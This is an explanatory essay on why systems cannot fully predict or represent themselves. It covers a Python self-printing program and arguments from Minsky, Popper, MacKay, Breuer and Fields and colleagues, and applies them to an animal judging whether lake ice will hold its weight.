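A short program in the language Python shows how a program can print its own text:

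```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text with a gap marked %r. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the same text and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. (The \n starts a new line, and the doubled %% prints as a single %.) The program avoids an endless series by using the stored text twice, once as a pattern and once as the text to copy into it.

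A programmer can add other instructions to such a program and include them in the stored text. The program can then pass its own text to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and compute what it would do with a different input. Minsky also described this possibility. The stored text gives the program a complete model of its own design.

A program's text leaves out what the program is doing at the moment, because the text stays the same while the contents of the computer's memory keep changing. Minsky thought that no machine could analyse precisely what it was doing at each step while doing it, because it would never get past the first step. But it could examine a recorded past state in full if it had enough memory.

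### The program that does the opposite

A program may be unable to predict what it will do even if it has a complete description of itself. For example, a robot at the lake could run a program that predicts whether it will cross and then does the opposite. Any prediction it makes will be wrong, even if the program is only a few lines long and the robot has every line in memory.

Predicting a probability may help, depending on how the robot reacts to it. If the robot crosses whenever the predicted probability of crossing, *p*, is below 50% and stays otherwise, every prediction is still wrong. If it instead crosses with probability 1 − *p*, a prediction of 50% is accurate, because it makes the robot cross half the time. Reflective oracles, which some versions of AIXI use, avoid the same problem by answering at random.

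*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that we can't always predict what an agent will do if she is free to choose, even with full information about her and her situation. The robot follows a fixed rule, so freedom doesn't seem essential to the problem. An engineer could run a copy of the robot to learn exactly what the original would do, as long as the engineer didn't give the prediction to the original, which would then act against it.

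Time sets another limit. Suppose a robot has to finish an exact simulation of its whole decision before it acts. The simulated robot has to do the same, so the simulation contains another simulation, and none of them ever finishes. Let *T* be the time the robot takes to decide, *t* the time it spends on everything except predicting itself, and *k* the time the prediction takes as a fraction of *T*. Then

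*T* = *t* + *kT*

If the prediction takes as long as the decision itself, *k* is 1 and the equation has no solution unless *t* is zero. If a rough prediction takes only a tenth as long, and everything else takes 9 seconds, the robot decides in 10 seconds and spends one of them predicting itself. It could predict itself that quickly from a remembered habit, such as "I usually turn left here", but not by running through every step. The chess program from earlier avoids the problem in a similar way, by looking fewer moves ahead when it works out its own later play.

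### Predictors inside the world they predict

In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), the philosopher Karl Popper used related arguments against the idea that classical physics would let us predict everything. He considered a physical calculating machine that has to predict its own future in full detail. It needs complete, current information about its state. But recording that information changes its state, so it needs a further record, which changes its state again. Popper compared this to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it.

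Popper's argument assumes that the machine must predict every detail from a description that is fully up to date. A machine that only has to predict its battery level an hour from now can ignore the tiny amount of charge it uses to write down the answer. Popper used "indeterminism" to mean that some events can't be predicted in this complete way from within the world, so his argument doesn't show that those events have no sufficient causes.

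The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to choice in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose an observer has a perfect description of a man's brain and correctly predicts that he will choose tea. If the man hears the prediction and believes it, his brain changes, because his beliefs depend on the state of his brain. The description is then out of date. The observer might find a different description that would become correct if the man believed it. But that description would be incorrect if he didn't believe it, so he could reject it without being mistaken. MacKay concluded that before the man chooses, no complete account of his brain exists that he would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

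This assumes that every change of belief changes some part of the brain that the description covers. Even if that is true, an observer who keeps quiet can correctly predict that the man will choose tea. The man could also hear a less detailed prediction, such as that he will choose tea as he does every morning, and still choose it. MacKay's argument shows that the man and the observer stand in different relations to a complete description. It is much less clear whether it shows that the man's choice is free.

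Thomas Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) concerns a system's present state instead of its future. Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches and uses three of them to record the state of the whole machine. The machine can be in 1,024 states, but the three recording switches have only eight settings. Each setting is therefore compatible with 128 states of the other seven switches, and the record doesn't show which of these states they are in. A separate machine with ten recording switches could distinguish all 1,024 states.

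Breuer proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. He assumed that the observer is only part of the system and that the system can be in different states while the observer's state stays the same. His result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects them. It is consistent with Minsky's claim about complete descriptions, because a program's text can be very short even when its memory could be in an enormous number of states. The machine with ten switches can also use one switch to record whether more than half of the others are on.

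### A theorem about finite systems

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) make the most sweeping claim of this kind in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. They consider a finite system and its finite environment, which affect each other only across a boundary that carries a limited amount of information. They assume the two are separable, which in quantum terms means they aren't entangled, so each has a definite state of its own.

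To learn anything from a measurement, a system needs a standard, as someone measuring a table needs a ruler. The system has to build this standard out of its own parts, and Fields and colleagues call the result a quantum reference frame. They prove that a system can't use one of its reference frames to determine that frame's size or everything the frame does with its inputs. It can't determine these things about its other reference frames either, and one part of a system can't determine them about another part.

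The proof is mainly a counting argument. A frame that reads eight bits at the boundary generally needs more than eight bits of machinery to interpret them, so it never receives enough information to count its own parts. Fields and colleagues connect this with an older theorem by Edward Moore about black boxes, devices that can be tested only from outside. Suppose a box has shown a green light every time its button was pressed. It may contain a counter that will turn the light red on the thousandth press, and no shorter series of presses can rule this out. The theorem extends this to an agent that experiments on itself.

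They also conclude that one part of a system can't deliberately change another part's reference frame into a particular new one. And every system will receive some inputs it couldn't have predicted, however many layers it adds to monitor those below. For example, they argue that no part of an artificial neural network has access to the network's overall layout or to the function the network computes.

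The theorem allows self-models, but Fields and colleagues say they can only be "heuristic", or rules of thumb, which a system can learn only with help from its environment and can never complete. They also call self-knowledge fundamentally "confabulatory", meaning that people make it up without realizing it. This goes further than the theorem, which concerns complete knowledge of what a system does with every input. A robot arm that predicts its hand will touch a ball can test this by moving. One success doesn't prove that the whole model is right, but the prediction wasn't made up.

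The theorem places the same limits on models of other things. An animal can't learn how the lake's ice would respond to every possible load, but it can learn that the ice held a 90 kg animal this morning.

### Which of these limits affect a sense of weight?

If a 70 kg animal comes to a frozen lake just after a 90 kg animal has crossed the ice, it only has to know that it weighs less than the other animal. Popper's problem doesn't matter here, because forming the estimate doesn't change the animal's weight by anything close to 20 kg. Breuer's doesn't either, because the animal has to distinguish only two possibilities. Its footprints in the mud, or the way a branch bends under it, can provide the help that Fields and colleagues say it needs. Its weight doesn't depend on what it predicts, so believing the estimate can't make the estimate wrong.

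The limits begin to matter when the answer depends on what the animal will decide later. Suppose it plans to cross, look for food on the far side, and come back in the afternoon. If it finds a lot of food and chooses to carry 60 kg of it home, it and its load will weigh 130 kg, and it can't tell from the morning's crossings whether the ice will hold that. In the morning it may not be able to reliably predict how much it will choose to carry. But it can work out in advance that the ice should hold it without a load and might not hold it with one, and leave the choice until it has seen the food.
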